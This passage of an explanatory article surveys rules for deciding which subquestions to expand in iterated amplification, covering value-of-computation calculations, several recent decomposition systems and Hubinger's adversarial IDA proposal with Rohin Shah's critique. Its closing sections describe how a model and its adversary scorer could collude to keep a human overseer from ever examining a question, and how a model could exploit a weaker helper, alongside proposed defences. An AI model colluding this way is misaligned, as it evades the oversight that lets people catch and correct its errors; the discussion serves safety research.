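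The system can learn this decision end to end. During training it both answers every question directly and decomposes it, so a model can learn to predict when decomposing is worth the extra computation. Alternatively, the system can use a calibrated model to answer directly and decompose the question when the model's confidence is low. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels.

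If the fast and slow processes both fail on a certain kind of question, a confidence rule will keep using the slow one, whereas a learned rule can be trained to skip it because it doesn't help. *Machine Learning Projects on IDA* (2019), a post summarising the proposal, says extra computation should go to inputs that are "hard but solvable". Without an answer key, however, training the learned rule can show only that the slow answer differs from the fast one, not that it is better.

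During training, the scheme lets developers skip amplification for any class of question that the distilled model already answers perfectly. Once the system is in use, the scheme lets it divide a fixed amount of time across a batch of questions, spending more on those that would benefit. Evans and colleagues also asked which problems to decompose first and how far the recursion should go, and left both questions open.

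They suggested mathematics and running computer programs as test cases, since an experimenter can easily vary how much computation each problem needs. Any adaptive rule would have to beat a fixed amount of computation and simple rules of thumb for harder problems. They weren't sure that a clever rule was necessary, and noted that AlphaZero used a fixed proportion of its remaining match time on each move. As of June 2019, they were not working on the project.

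### What an expansion is worth

A confidence rule leaves out how much the subquestion matters and how many resources an expansion uses. The value of computation, which Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed in 1991, includes both. It comes from metareasoning, the study of how to choose which reasoning to do. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines it as the expected improvement in a decision from performing a computation and continuing optimally, minus a penalty for the computations involved. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the matching stopping rule, which is to stop thinking and act when no computation has positive value.

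For a single expansion in a question tree, this becomes

value = weight × (accuracy if expanded − accuracy if answered directly) − price per call × number of calls.

Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per call, meaning the designer would give up one percentage point of the top answer's chance of being right to save one call. An expansion takes 7 calls, so its penalty is 0.07.

| Subquestion | Confidence in direct answer | Gain from expanding | Cost of 7 calls | Value |
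|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 90% | 0.015 | 0.07 | −0.055 |
| Cost | 60% | 0.060 | 0.07 | −0.010 |
| Risks | 75% | 0.075 | 0.07 | +0.005 |

Only the subquestion about risks is worth expanding. The system should then stop at 84%, even if budget remains. A rule that expands the answer with the lowest confidence would choose the subquestion about cost instead, using 0.07 to gain 0.06. No confidence threshold would expand only the subquestion about risks, because the answer about cost has lower confidence. A threshold of 70% expands only the one about cost, and a threshold of 80% expands both.

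The result depends on the price per call. At 0.005, the subquestions on cost and risks are both worth expanding. Below about 0.002, all three subquestions are, and a fixed depth of 2 gives the same result as the more careful rule.

The penalty per call also limits how many calls are worth making. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proved that the best policy's average number of computations can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for one computation. Perfect information would raise the transit answer's chance of being correct from 76.5% to 100%, a gain of 0.235. With a penalty of 0.01 per call, the best policy would make at most 23.5 calls on average, however large the tree.

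The value of a computation can also depend on what the system knows about other options. Hay and colleagues give an example with three options. Option A is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal chance, option B is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal chance, and option C has a known value. The system can look up the value of A or B before choosing, but each lookup subtracts 0.2 from the final value.

If C is worth 0, looking up B is useless, since B is still the best choice even if it turns out to be worth only 0.25. Looking up A is worth 0.25, before subtracting the effort of the lookup. If C is worth 1, looking up B is worth 0.375, because the system can switch to C when B turns out badly, while looking up A is still worth 0.25. Changing C's value therefore makes B the better one to look up instead of A, even though A and B have not changed.

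So scoring each subquestion in isolation can't always give the best order. In the transit case, if the answer about usefulness strongly favours one design, a moderate mistake about cost is less likely to reverse the verdict. A system should therefore update the weights as answers come in.

### When the confidence is wrong

The calculation for the transit question assumes that the model's confidence is accurate. Suppose the model assigns 90% confidence to its answer about risks, but the true probability that the answer is right is 75%. An expanded answer is right 90% of the time, so the calculated gain from expanding is zero. The system accepts the direct answer and misses a real gain of 7.5 points.

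When this much gain is required to justify expanding, a far smaller error in the reported confidence is enough to prevent it. At a reported confidence of 76%, the calculated gain exactly equals the required gain, so a report of 77% would prevent the expansion. If half as much gain were required, the report would have to reach 83%.

Underconfidence wastes calls. If the model's confidence on the usefulness subquestion is 60%, the calculated gain is 0.3 × (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.105. This exceeds the 0.07 penalty for expanding the subquestion, so the system expands it even though the real gain is only 0.015. An error in confidence changes the calculated gain by the error times the subquestion's weight, so calibration matters most on the subquestions with the most weight.

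Before the model answers a question, a system can estimate only the model's success rate on it, as Yang and colleagues did with their probe. Once the model has answered directly, confidence in that answer is much more useful than the estimated success rate.

Direct answers to the cost subquestion are right 60% of the time, and expanding it gains less on average than the 0.07 needed to justify the calls. If a perfect judge could identify the wrong direct answers, and expansion were still right 90% of the time in those cases, expanding a wrong answer would gain 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The system would never expand a right answer. With such a judge for all three subquestions, the top answer would be right 97.8% of the time, using 5.25 calls for expansion on average. Expanding everything takes 21 calls and reaches only 91.5%, because some expansions replace a right answer with a wrong one.

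No such judge exists, and questions where the direct answer fails are probably also harder to expand. Still, the example suggests that a designer may gain more from judging individual answers better than from increasing the budget.

### Looking more than one step ahead

The full definition of the value of computation assumes that the system continues optimally afterwards. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable. Practical rules therefore usually consider only the next step, as the transit calculation did.

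One-step rules tend to stop too early. Suppose that expanding the cost subquestion once leaves its answer at 60%, because the estimate of construction costs is still a guess, while expanding that estimate as well would bring the answer to 98%. With a penalty of 0.004 per call, the 14 calls incur a penalty of 0.056 and gain 0.2 × 0.38 = 0.076. The two expansions are worthwhile together, but the first gains nothing alone, so a one-step rule rejects it and never reaches the second.

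Hay and colleagues proved that, in their model, whenever the one-step rule recommends another computation, the best policy also continues. The rule can therefore err only by stopping too early. If the estimates are sound, a designer can trust the rule when it recommends expanding and should be more doubtful when it recommends stopping.

Kamar and Horvitz (2015), in *Planning for Crowdsourcing Hierarchical Tasks*, faced this problem in deciding whether to ask volunteers for another opinion on a galaxy. The questions formed a tree of nine subtasks, in which each answer determined the next question. When the image software's verdict already had high confidence, changing it could take many opinions, so a short lookahead could miss their value. A longer lookahead soon required too much computation, because there were 38,000 possible states with up to two volunteers and 1.4 million with up to three.

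They sampled possible futures instead and simplified the choice. One version estimated the value of asking a volunteer every applicable question, and another treated each subtask separately. Similarly, in a question tree, a system could estimate the value of a whole subtree at once, or plan several levels under one subquestion while ignoring the others.

### Why AlphaZero's rule doesn't carry over

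AlphaZero already has a rule for choosing which branch of a tree to explore, and amplification resembles AlphaZero in other ways. At each position, its search follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*).

Here *Q* is the average result the search has found below that move, and *P* is the probability the network initially gave the move. *N* is the number of visits to the position, *n* is the number of times the search has tried the move, and *c* is a constant. *Q* is higher for moves that have done well so far, and the rest of the formula is higher for moves the search has hardly tried.

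The difficulty for a question tree is finding a *Q*. The rules of a game determine whether it ends in a win, a loss or a draw. AlphaZero's network learns to predict those results, so even its scores for unfinished games are based on something outside the network. No rule determines whether a list of a transit design's risks is good. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li et al., 2026) points out that subtasks a model invents for itself "carry no ground truth", even when somebody can check the final result.

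A model could grade its own subanswers, but Wei Dai's objection to an unreliable judge would apply. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger has proposed training a second model, an adversary, to provide the score.

Even a reliable score would not be enough, because game trees and question trees combine their branches differently. A player makes only one move, so the search can neglect bad moves, but H usually needs all the subanswers, and the worst one may most need more work. If *Q* measured the quality of subanswers, AlphaZero's rule would tend to send calls to the subquestion that already had the best answer.

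Hay and colleagues raise a further objection, which also applies to games. AlphaZero's formula belongs to a family of rules developed for bandit problems, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines and every pull costs money. In a search, simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so there is less reason to avoid options that look poor. Bandit rules also don't specify when to stop. Rules based on the value of computation did better in their experiments, including in Go.

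### Splitting only after a failure

Language-model systems have mostly taken a simpler approach, trying the task first and splitting it only if the attempt fails. An early example is *ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller et al., 2023), in which one model, the executor, attempts the whole task and then outputs "task completed" or "task failed". After a failure, a planner splits the task, typically into three to five steps, and the system handles each step the same way, up to a maximum depth. The planner also marks whether all the steps have to succeed or one is enough, as when looking for a mug in several cupboards.

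With GPT-3.5, the success rates in per cent were:

| Task | Never split | Always split once | Split after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text game | 43.3 | 43.3 | 71.6 |
| Online shopping | 32 | 17 | 44 |
| Crafting items from recipes | 19 | 27 | 52 |

On the shopping task, always splitting was worse than never splitting. ADaPT split tasks into more levels when they required it, using an average of 1.9 levels to succeed at recipes two levels deep and 2.8 at recipes three levels deep. It made about as many calls as methods that retry the whole task, so making more calls does not explain its advantage over them.

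ADaPT worked because its executor could usually detect whether it had succeeded from the game's feedback, such as a message that a cupboard was empty. That condition still matters, even though GPT-3.5 is long out of date. A wrong answer about maintenance costs produces no error message, and Prasad and colleagues say that extending the method to question answering may require better self-evaluation.

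Newer question-answering systems use the model's confidence to detect failure. *PruneRAG* (2026) describes a question tree that accepts an answer only above a confidence threshold. *Thinker* (2025) requires the model to judge its own answer reliable and the least probable token in the answer's key part to clear a threshold. Using the minimum catches a single doubtful token that an average could hide. For example, if the four tokens of a date have probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.40, the average is 0.84 but the minimum is 0.40.

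*D²F-ReAG* (2026) also splits only the questions that remain unsolved. When it judges the reasoning behind a subanswer reliable, it rewrites the related subquestions to include the new information.

All three tests are close to the confidence-based option of Evans and colleagues. None measures how much a subquestion matters to the top answer, so on the transit question they would favour expanding the subquestion about cost over the one about risks.

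### Predicting difficulty before answering

CARD, a system from January 2026, decides whether to split before the model has tried to answer. Qasim, Zhang and Rehman (2026), in *Complexity Agnostic Recursive Decomposition of Thoughts*, trained a small model on 100,000 annotated problems to predict 30 features of a problem from its text. Four of them make up a complexity score from 0 to 10:

score = 0.30 × steps + 0.25 × traps + 0.25 × difficulty + 0.20 × chance of failure.

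"Steps" is the predicted number of reasoning steps, "traps" measures how misleading the problem is, and the last feature is the predicted chance that a model with 7 billion parameters would fail. If the score is below 3, the model answers directly. Otherwise it splits the problem into the predicted number of steps, and the small model scores each step in turn:

- below 3, the step gets one attempt;
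- from 3 up to 6, it gets 1.5 times its score, rounded up, which makes 5 to 9 attempts;
- at 6 or above, it gets 10 attempts.

The system makes more attempts at harder steps, then combines the best attempt at each step. A step with a difficulty score of 4.2, for example, gets 7 attempts (1.5 × 4.2 = 6.3, rounded up). Although the paper's title includes the word "recursive", the published algorithm splits a problem only once, so even a hard step gets no subquestions of its own.

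Qasim and colleagues tested CARD with three small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH-500, a harder set of 500. They compared it with direct answers, step-by-step reasoning, a tree search, and a method that always splits into three tiers. CARD had the highest accuracy in all six combinations of model and test. With the largest of the three, Qwen3-1.7B, the results were:

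| Method | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 87.5% | 1,798 | 84.6% | 1,867 |
| Fixed three tiers | 87.9% | 1,987 | 85.2% | 2,156 |
| CARD | 89.2% | 921 | 86.8% | 1,089 |

The saving in tokens is large, but the 2.2-point gain in accuracy amounts to only 11 of the 500 problems, and Qasim and colleagues give no error bars.

CARD's accuracy figures are also inconsistent. When the GSM8K results are split into four groups by difficulty, CARD uses 367 tokens on the easiest group, with 94.2% accuracy, and 1,897 on the hardest, with 71.2%. If the groups are equal in size, CARD's overall averages are 86.7% accuracy and 1,016 tokens, but the main results report 89.2% and 921. An accuracy of 86.7% would be lower than that of answering directly. Until somebody explains the discrepancy, the evidence that CARD saves tokens is stronger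 than the evidence that it improves answers.

The most useful result for amplification comes from a test in which Qasim and colleagues replaced the trained predictor with a language model asked to estimate complexity. Accuracy on GSM8K fell to 77.4%. It was 79.8% when the model was given three examples and 76.1% when it was asked to reason about the difficulty first. All three are well below the 87.5% that the model reached without splitting, so an adaptive rule with poor estimates can be worse than no rule.

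CARD also gives its hardest steps the most attempts, regardless of whether more attempts would help or how much each step matters. Qasim and colleagues acknowledge that it would need new features and annotations to work outside mathematics.

### Learning when to recurse

A designer can also leave out the thresholds and train the model to decide. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, used reinforcement learning to train a model that can hand subtasks to new copies of itself. Each copy either does its task or delegates parts of it, down to a maximum depth. Its reward is

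its own success + λ × the share of its subtasks that succeeded.

The constant λ sets how strongly training encourages delegation. Gandhi and colleagues set it to zero in two of their three experiments, where the model already delegated enough to learn from. When they rewarded the number of successful subtasks rather than the share, the model launched many easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success rate on the main task eventually collapsed.

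They compared the trained model with one trained to work alone. The steps and times below cover only tasks on which both got a result:

| Task | Score alone | Score with recursion | Steps alone | Steps with recursion | Seconds alone | Seconds with recursion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting items | 0.73 | 0.96 | 54 | 115 | 35.7 | 19.8 |
| Questions about long transcripts | 0.20 | 0.32 | 7.1 | 61.5 | 12.6 | 175.4 |
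| Web research | 0.24 | 0.40 | 5.2 | 121.2 | 13.3 | 233.0 |

Recursion always took more steps, but it saved time on crafting because most of the subtasks could run in parallel. In web research each step usually depends on the one before, and only 1.6% of the delegated subtasks ran at the same time as others.

The model also learned to use different depths for different tasks, which a fixed depth doesn't allow. On the transcripts it nearly always split the text once and stopped. In web research its maximum depth averaged 2.9 on questions that both models solved and 4 on those that only the recursive model solved. But the main comparison is with a model that never delegates, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from choosing when to delegate and how much from being able to delegate at all.

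Lyu and colleagues found that training was essential. Merely giving a small model the option to delegate raised its success rate by 3 to 4 points on two sets of text games. When they trained it with Gandhi and colleagues' method, it outperformed a model trained to work alone by about 40 points on one set and 13 on the other.

Their own system, SERA, also trains the model to judge its subtasks. Before delegating, the model writes a weighted list of success criteria, which it can't change after seeing the result. Training rewards criteria that rank successful attempts above failed ones. After this training, the model's success rate rose from 65.1% to 67.5% when it generated two candidates at each point in the tree and kept the better one. The same procedure didn't improve an untrained model's success rate.

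SERA's criteria thus partly replace the score that AlphaZero gets from the game. But to train them, Lyu and colleagues needed a program to check subtasks in one set of games and a separate language model as a judge in the other. The transit question has no such program and no reliable judge.

SERA also rewards each decision to delegate. If the whole task succeeds, the reward is the share of the tree's lowest-level subtasks that fall under that decision, so a delegation covering 6 of 12 earns 0.5. This added 4.8 points on the games whose subtasks depend on each other but didn't help on crafting. The reward counts every lowest-level subtask equally. As a next step, Lyu and colleagues suggest weighting subtasks by importance, which is why risks came before cost in the transit example.

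## Scoring subquestions with a model that predicts bad answers

The rules that split a question after a failure mostly rely on a model's confidence in its own answer. *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA* (Hubinger, 2019) instead trains a second model, the adversary, on past mistakes to predict where the first model will do badly. This is the most explicit selection rule written for amplification.

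Hubinger wanted to use human time only where it would help the model most. He took the idea of an opponent from AI safety via debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. His adversary instead takes a question and the model's answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. He stressed that this was not a plan for building an aligned general AI, and that "a whole bunch of issues" would stop it from working.

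### Expanding the worse of two answers

H has two jobs, fanning out and fanning in. When fanning out, H reads a question and either answers it or writes two subquestions. When fanning in, H reads the answers to those subquestions and either answers the original question or writes two more subquestions.

The same model can do both jobs and answer questions directly, because it fans out by answering the question "what should be done with this question?" The adversary can likewise score an answer, a way of splitting a question, or a way of combining two subanswers.

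Amplification then works as follows.

1. The system takes a question from the training set, or one that an adversary has produced.
2. H fans out. If H answers the question, the procedure ends.
3. If H writes two subquestions, the model answers both directly and the adversary scores each answer.
4. The system adds a random number to each score and expands the subquestion with the lower total, which means repeating the procedure from step 2 with that subquestion. For the other subquestion, it keeps the model's direct answer.
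5. H fans in. If H writes two more subquestions, the system returns to step 3.

Suppose H splits the transit question into which design costs less and which has the more serious risks. The adversary scores the model's answer on cost at −1.2 and the model's answer on risks at −0.4. If the random numbers don't reverse the order, the cost question goes to H, who might split it into construction and maintenance costs. H later reads the expanded answer on cost next to the model's direct answer on risks, and can still ask about usefulness in a second pair of subquestions.

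When H asks only one pair of subquestions each time, the system follows a single path down the tree. Over ten levels, H handles 11 questions and makes 21 decisions (ten splits, ten combinations and one direct answer at the bottom). Working through the whole tree would take 2,047 questions and 3,070 decisions. The model and the adversary each make 20 calls, two per split.

The saving shrinks quickly as H asks for more pairs. With two pairs per question, the system expands two subquestions under each one, which brings the total back to 2,047 questions over ten levels. Hubinger set no limit on the number of pairs or on the depth. H decides when to stop splitting, and Hubinger wrote only that the procedure "should eventually produce an answer".

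### What the two models learn

After each run, the developers train both models. Stored copies of the post are missing the formulas for the losses (the measures of error that training reduces), so the descriptions here are based on the post's definitions and comments. The model's main loss measures how far its direct answer was from the answer that amplification produced. Two other losses compare the model's splits and combinations with H's.

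The adversary predicts the negative of the model's loss, so 0 is the best possible score and lower scores mean worse answers. The adversary's error is therefore the sum of its prediction and the loss. If it predicts −1.2 and the loss is 1.2, the error is zero. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, took the sum for a typo because a prediction error is normally a difference. Hubinger explained that he had reversed the sign on purpose and admitted that this was confusing.

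The model gives every possible answer a probability, and the usual loss for such a model is the negative natural logarithm of the target answer's probability. With this loss, a score of −1.2 means a predicted probability of 30% for the amplified answer, and a score of −0.4 means 67%. These probabilities can be lower than the model's accuracy, because a right answer can have several wordings and the loss counts only one of them.

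That would be a serious problem for long answers. Suppose the model gives each character of the target answer a probability of 90%. A ten-character answer then has a loss of 1.05 and a 200-character answer has a loss of 21.1, even though the model predicts each character equally well. The system would nearly always expand the subquestion with the longer answer. Dividing the loss by the length would help. Hubinger's later post *Synthesizing amplification and debate* (2020) compares answers using an unspecified "natural language distance metric". To solve the problem, such a metric would have to recognise when two differently worded lists contain the same risks.

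Both losses compare the model with amplification, since nobody knows the true answer. If the direct and amplified answers contain the same mistake, the loss is low and the adversary learns not to select the question. This does little harm when choosing what to expand, because expansion would not have fixed the mistake. But a good score shows only that expanding the question would probably not change the answer.

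In the opposite case, the system wastes human time on a question that people answer differently. Suppose ten people would each name a different colour for the stations. Even a perfectly trained model can give each answer only a 10% probability, so its loss stays at about 2.3. The adversary correctly predicts a score of −2.3, and the system expands the colour question 87% of the time when it is paired with the risks question. More training never lowers that share, because the loss comes from disagreement between people.

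### Distillation and iteration

Distillation repeats the procedure without H or the adversary's choice. The model splits a question, answers both halves directly and combines the answers, which takes four calls. The developers then train the model to give the combined answer in one call, and train the adversary to predict how well the model does.

In this step the model learns from its own output, so it gains no new information from H. Hubinger included the step to get more training out of the same number of calls to H. He said that it wasn't strictly necessary and that designers might prefer to use amplification alone.

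In the third stage, iteration, the developers run amplification again with a partly automated H. Whenever the procedure calls for H, the adversary first scores what the model would do. If the score exceeds a confidence threshold, α, the system uses the model's output; otherwise, it asks the real H. The comparison is partly random, as in amplification.

In amplification, expanding a subquestion always means sending it to H. Iteration separates the decision to expand a subquestion from the decision to call H. The model can split the subquestion itself, so the system may need H only to combine the subanswers, and only when the adversary predicts that the model would do this badly. A difficult question whose parts are all familiar might therefore take a large tree of model calls but very little human time.

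Hubinger relied on this stage in later work. *Synthesizing amplification and debate* describes a debate between copies of a human helped by a model, which is trained both to win and to match the amplified answers. Involving a human in every call would be far too slow, so the system decides at random whether calling H is worth it, and the post cites the 2019 proposal as one way to do this. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) adds that the model can stand in for H more often when it is confident, and that the result is "effectively the same". This depends on the model's confidence being right, because a confident mistake goes into the training data as if H had made it.

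### Why the choice is partly random

The adversary gets feedback on an answer only when the system expands the question and produces something to compare the answer with. At first its scores are close to guesses. If the system always expanded the lower-scoring subquestion, it might never expand one whose answer the adversary had overrated, and the adversary would get no feedback to correct the error.

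Random noise prevents this by giving every subquestion some chance of being expanded. The noise for each subquestion comes from a Gumbel distribution, which has a long tail of large positive values. It can be computed as −log(−log *u*), where *u* is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If *u* is 0.9 for cost and 0.5 for risks, the noise is 2.25 and 0.37. The totals are then 1.05 for cost and −0.03 for risks, so the system expands risks even though its score was better.

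With two subquestions, the chance of expanding the first is

1 / (1 + e^(*S*₁ − *S*₂)),

where *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the scores. For −1.2 and −0.4 this is 69%, so the system expands cost about seven times in ten and risks the other three.

The size of the noise matters as much as the scores. Huijben, Kool and colleagues (2021) describe a setting called the temperature in *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions*. The choice is almost certain when the temperature is near zero and almost even when it is very high. If the noise were a quarter of the standard size, 96% of the expansions would go to the cost subquestion, compared with 55% if it were four times the standard size. Hubinger didn't specify a size, and the right one depends on how far apart the scores usually are.

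With three or more subquestions, the sign of the noise matters too. The Gumbel-max trick, which Hubinger cites as his reason for using Gumbel noise, adds the noise to each option's score and takes the highest total. This selects each option with probability proportional to e^score, which is known as Boltzmann exploration. Hubinger also adds the noise but takes the lowest total. To get Boltzmann probabilities that favour low scores, a designer has to subtract the noise instead.

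If usefulness joins the other two subquestions with a score of −0.1, the chances of expansion are:

| Subquestion | Score | Noise subtracted | Noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | −1.2 | 56% | 60% |
| Risks | −0.4 | 25% | 24% |
| Usefulness | −0.1 | 19% | 16% |

The gap widens with more options. *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components* (Carson, Sun and Sun, 2024) compares the same two kinds of noise in an economic model of people choosing between five pairs of running shoes. The best-rated pair has a 43.7% share in the version that matches subtracted noise here and 52.7% in the version that matches added noise. The worst-rated pair has 7.6% and 3.2%, respectively.

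If an adversary chooses among five subquestions with the same spacing between scores, adding the noise instead of subtracting it would more than halve the chance of checking the answer the adversary rates most reliable. Checking that answer is one of the main purposes of the noise. With two subquestions, adding and subtracting the noise are equivalent, so the original procedure works as Hubinger intended. He was confident that a designer could drop the limit of two subquestions, but a designer who does so should also subtract the noise.

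Choosing unevenly also distorts measurements of the model's performance. If the predicted losses of 1.2 and 0.4 are accurate, the average over both subquestions is 0.8, but the average over the expanded ones is 0.95 because the system expands the cost subquestion more often. Hubinger compares his technique to importance sampling, which has a correction for this. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* explains that importance sampling draws more samples from the cases of interest, then multiplies each result by its original probability divided by its new one. Here, that would multiply each loss on the cost subquestion by 0.5/0.69 = 0.72 and each loss on the risks subquestion by 0.5/0.31 = 1.61, which brings the average back to 0.8. A designer who wants to train the model more on its weakest subjects might leave the training data uneven and correct only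 the measurement.

### Expanding both subquestions or neither

Shah liked the idea but questioned separating distillation from amplification. He thought the reason to separate them was to let amplification run without machine learning, which avoids the difficulties of a model learning from its own output. Hubinger's procedure trains the model during amplification, so it has those difficulties anyway. Shah also saw no reason to expand exactly one subquestion from every pair. If both direct answers are good, the expansion is wasted, and if both are bad, one goes uncorrected.

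He proposed a separate random decision for each subquestion, with a probability that depends on its score. In the version with a threshold, the system adds independent noise to the score and to α, and expands the subquestion if the score's total is lower. The chance of this is

1 / (1 + e^(*S* − α)).

With α = −0.8, the chance is 60% for cost and 40% for risks. Since the decisions are independent, there are four possible results:

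| Result | Chance |
|---|---|
| Expand cost only | 36% |
| Expand risks only | 16% |
| Expand both | 24% |
| Expand neither | 24% |

The system still expands one subquestion per pair on average, but the number now depends on the quality of the answers. If training raises both scores to −0.1, each subquestion has a 33% chance of being expanded, and the system expands neither 45% of the time. Shah pointed out that expanding neither reproduces distillation in exactly the cases where distillation makes sense, because H then combines two direct answers from the model.

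Hubinger replied that distillation was meant to save calls to H. He agreed that merging iteration into amplification was probably a good idea, but said that α would then need annealing (gradual adjustment during training) because the adversary "starts out really bad". Presumably α would start high, so the system expands almost everything, and fall as the scores become more reliable. In his staged version, the adversary is partly trained before the threshold is used, so he expected calls to H to fall on their own as the predictions improved. Shah answered that tuning α could give whatever sample efficiency a designer wanted, and that an annealing schedule could also make sense. Hubinger accepted the point about distillation.

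Shah's version is simpler and wastes less work on good answers, but it no longer guarantees a single path. If every question splits in two and each half has a 90% chance of expansion, the average number of expanded questions grows by a factor of 1.8 per level and reaches 357 at the tenth level. With a 33% chance, fewer than 2% of runs would reach the tenth level. On average, this number stops growing only when the average chance of expansion is 50% or less, which for typical scores means setting α no higher than the scores.

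This is worst early in training, when the direct answers are poor and the threshold is high, because the system would try to expand nearly the whole tree while H has the least help. A budget cap like the one Ought recommends would keep the number of calls finite. A designer could also start with Hubinger's rule of one expansion per pair and switch to Shah's rule once most scores are good.

### How bad an answer is and how much it matters

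Nobody appears to have published an implementation or test of Hubinger's procedure or Shah's amendment. The transit example can show what the rule would do if the adversary's predictions were accurate.

With one expansion, always choosing risks gives an 84% chance of a right top answer, and always choosing cost gives 82.5%. A coin toss between the two would average 83.25%. Hubinger's rule averages 83.0% because it chooses cost 69% of the time. The differences are small, but a perfectly informed adversary does worse than chance here because it predicts how bad each answer is and doesn't account for how much the answer matters.

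The damage can build up further down the tree, because once the system has expanded the cost subquestion, everything else it expands from that pair lies beneath cost. However deep it goes, that work can affect the top answer only through cost, which has a weight of 0.2. The direct answer on risks, which has a weight of 0.5, doesn't change unless H notices a problem or asks about risks again. The rule compares only the two halves of each split, so it can't return to a neglected branch when the current one becomes unimportant.

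The weights need to multiply the chance that an answer is wrong. The scores are losses, not chances, so multiplying them by the weights directly doesn't correct the order. Cost becomes −1.2 × 0.2 = −0.24 and risks becomes −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.20, so cost still comes first.

A designer could convert the scores into error rates by checking a sample of past answers. If 40% of answers with scores near −1.2 and 25% of those with scores near −0.4 turned out to be wrong, the weighted losses would again be 8.0 percentage points for cost and 12.5 for risks, so risks would come first.

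The noise would also need to shrink. As fractions, those losses are 0.08 and 0.125. Standard Gumbel noise is so much larger than the gap between them that only 51% of expansions would go to risks. If the noise were one-fiftieth of the size, 90% would go to risks. This correction still assumes that expansion would help both answers equally. To reproduce the value calculation, the designer would also have to estimate how often the expanded answers are right.

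H could state the weights when writing the subquestions, which takes little time but relies on H's guess about answers H hasn't seen. The guess could be fairly rough under Hubinger's rule, since only the relative weights of the two halves affect the choice. Shah's threshold needs absolute weights because it is applied to each subquestion separately. If legal problems have a weight of 0.4 within the risks question, their weight in the transit question is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, provided that losses add. Absolute weights would make expansion rarer at deeper levels, which would help limit the tree's growth.

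Alternatively, the developers could train the adversary to predict how much the answer one level up would change if the system expanded a given subquestion. The score would then include the weight. But each training example would need two versions of the higher answer, one with the expansion and one without, so H would have to combine the subanswers twice. The adversary might also learn to favour subquestions whose expansions change H's answer without improving it.

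Hubinger's original score is easier to defend as a rule for training. Expansion improves the answer on cost twice as much as the answer on risks, so the model would probably learn more from the cost question. Hubinger described the main benefit as active learning, in which a system chooses the examples that a person labels. He was aiming for sample efficiency more than for the best answer to any one question.

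### When one model outgrows the other

Hubinger warned that the adversary might make amplification less safe. His first concern was that either the model or the adversary could become much stronger than the other.

If a model becomes more capable than its adversary, its mistakes become too subtle for the adversary to predict, and the scores stop showing where help is needed. Even a model that isn't trying to deceive anyone could end up with errors that the adversary can't predict, because the system rarely corrects those errors. Suppose the adversary assigns −0.4 to a wrong answer on risks and −4 to the answer paired with it. The system would then expand risks about once in 37 runs.

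*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) considers when a main system is likely to exploit a weaker helper model. Exploitation is more likely if the helper directly supplies the main system's training signal, or if the main system understands its own situation. The risk also rises with the main system's ability, including the computing power it has to find exploits.

Hubinger's design is fairly cautious by the first of these tests. The model learns to match amplified answers, and the adversary's score only affects which subquestions get amplified answers. Training the model directly to get better scores from the adversary would be much riskier, because Wei Dai's objection to an unreliable judge would apply in full. Hubinger's design still leaves an answer uncorrected if the adversary overrates it.

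As a remedy, Hubinger suggested letting the model and the adversary call each other. The adversary could query the model about a doubtful step before scoring it, and would become more capable whenever the model did. The extra calls require more computation. The adversary would also inherit some of the model's blind spots, so its judgment would be least independent of the model on the questions where a separate check is most needed.

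### Keeping a question away from H

The second danger is that a model may pursue goals of its own. Training selects a model for a low loss, but as Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP (2021), the resulting model may itself be searching for ways to achieve an objective that can differ from the loss. If the model and the adversary both had such goals, Hubinger wrote, they could cooperate to make it "arbitrarily unlikely" that H is ever consulted on a particular question.

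Suppose the two models act together to keep H from examining whether a transit contractor's software is secure. The model gives a reassuring answer, and the adversary scores that answer well above the one paired with it. Under the selection formula, if the gap between the scores is 10, the system expands the security question about once in 22,000 runs. If the gap is 20, it does so about once in 485 million. Training can penalize the adversary's false predictions only when there is an expansion to compare them with.

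A minimum chance of expansion would make this harder. If the system expanded every subquestion at least 2% of the time whatever its score, H would have an 87% chance of seeing the security question at least once in 100 appearances. This protection weakens with depth. If the models steered the system away from the question at five successive levels, the chance of reaching it would be 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion. In the iteration stage, the model can also write the subquestions and could leave out the security question, so the developers would have to send some of the splits to H at random as well.

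Letting the models call each other would give the weaker one help, but it could also increase the risk that they cooperate, because they could use the calls to coordinate.

Another approach is to train models that have no reason to cooperate. Hubinger's 2020 overview discusses myopic models, which choose each output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to the answer HCH would give, and ignore the output's consequences. A myopic model would gain nothing by keeping a later question from H. Hubinger hoped that myopia might be easier to verify than deception is to detect directly, but he had no finished method for verifying it. In the 2019 post, he called the problem of cooperating models an open question, and he also left open whether some harmful reasoning would be impossible to locate even if the models weren't cooperating.

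## Choosing which questions to train on and which to put to a human

Hubinger's adversary chooses questions for H as a by-product of choosing what to expand. The first experiments with iterated amplification had no adversary. Their designers decided beforehand how often each kind of question would come up, which determined both what the model trained on and what H saw.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues trained a model on five algorithmic tasks. In each task, the model received a large set of facts, such as the edges of a graph, and answered questions about them. A short program took the place of H. It split every question in a fixed way and could look up single facts without error.

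| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after *k* identical shuffles? | Find where it is after half the shuffles, then do the same again from there | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of this variable? | Look up its definition, then find the values of the two variables in it | 6,000 |
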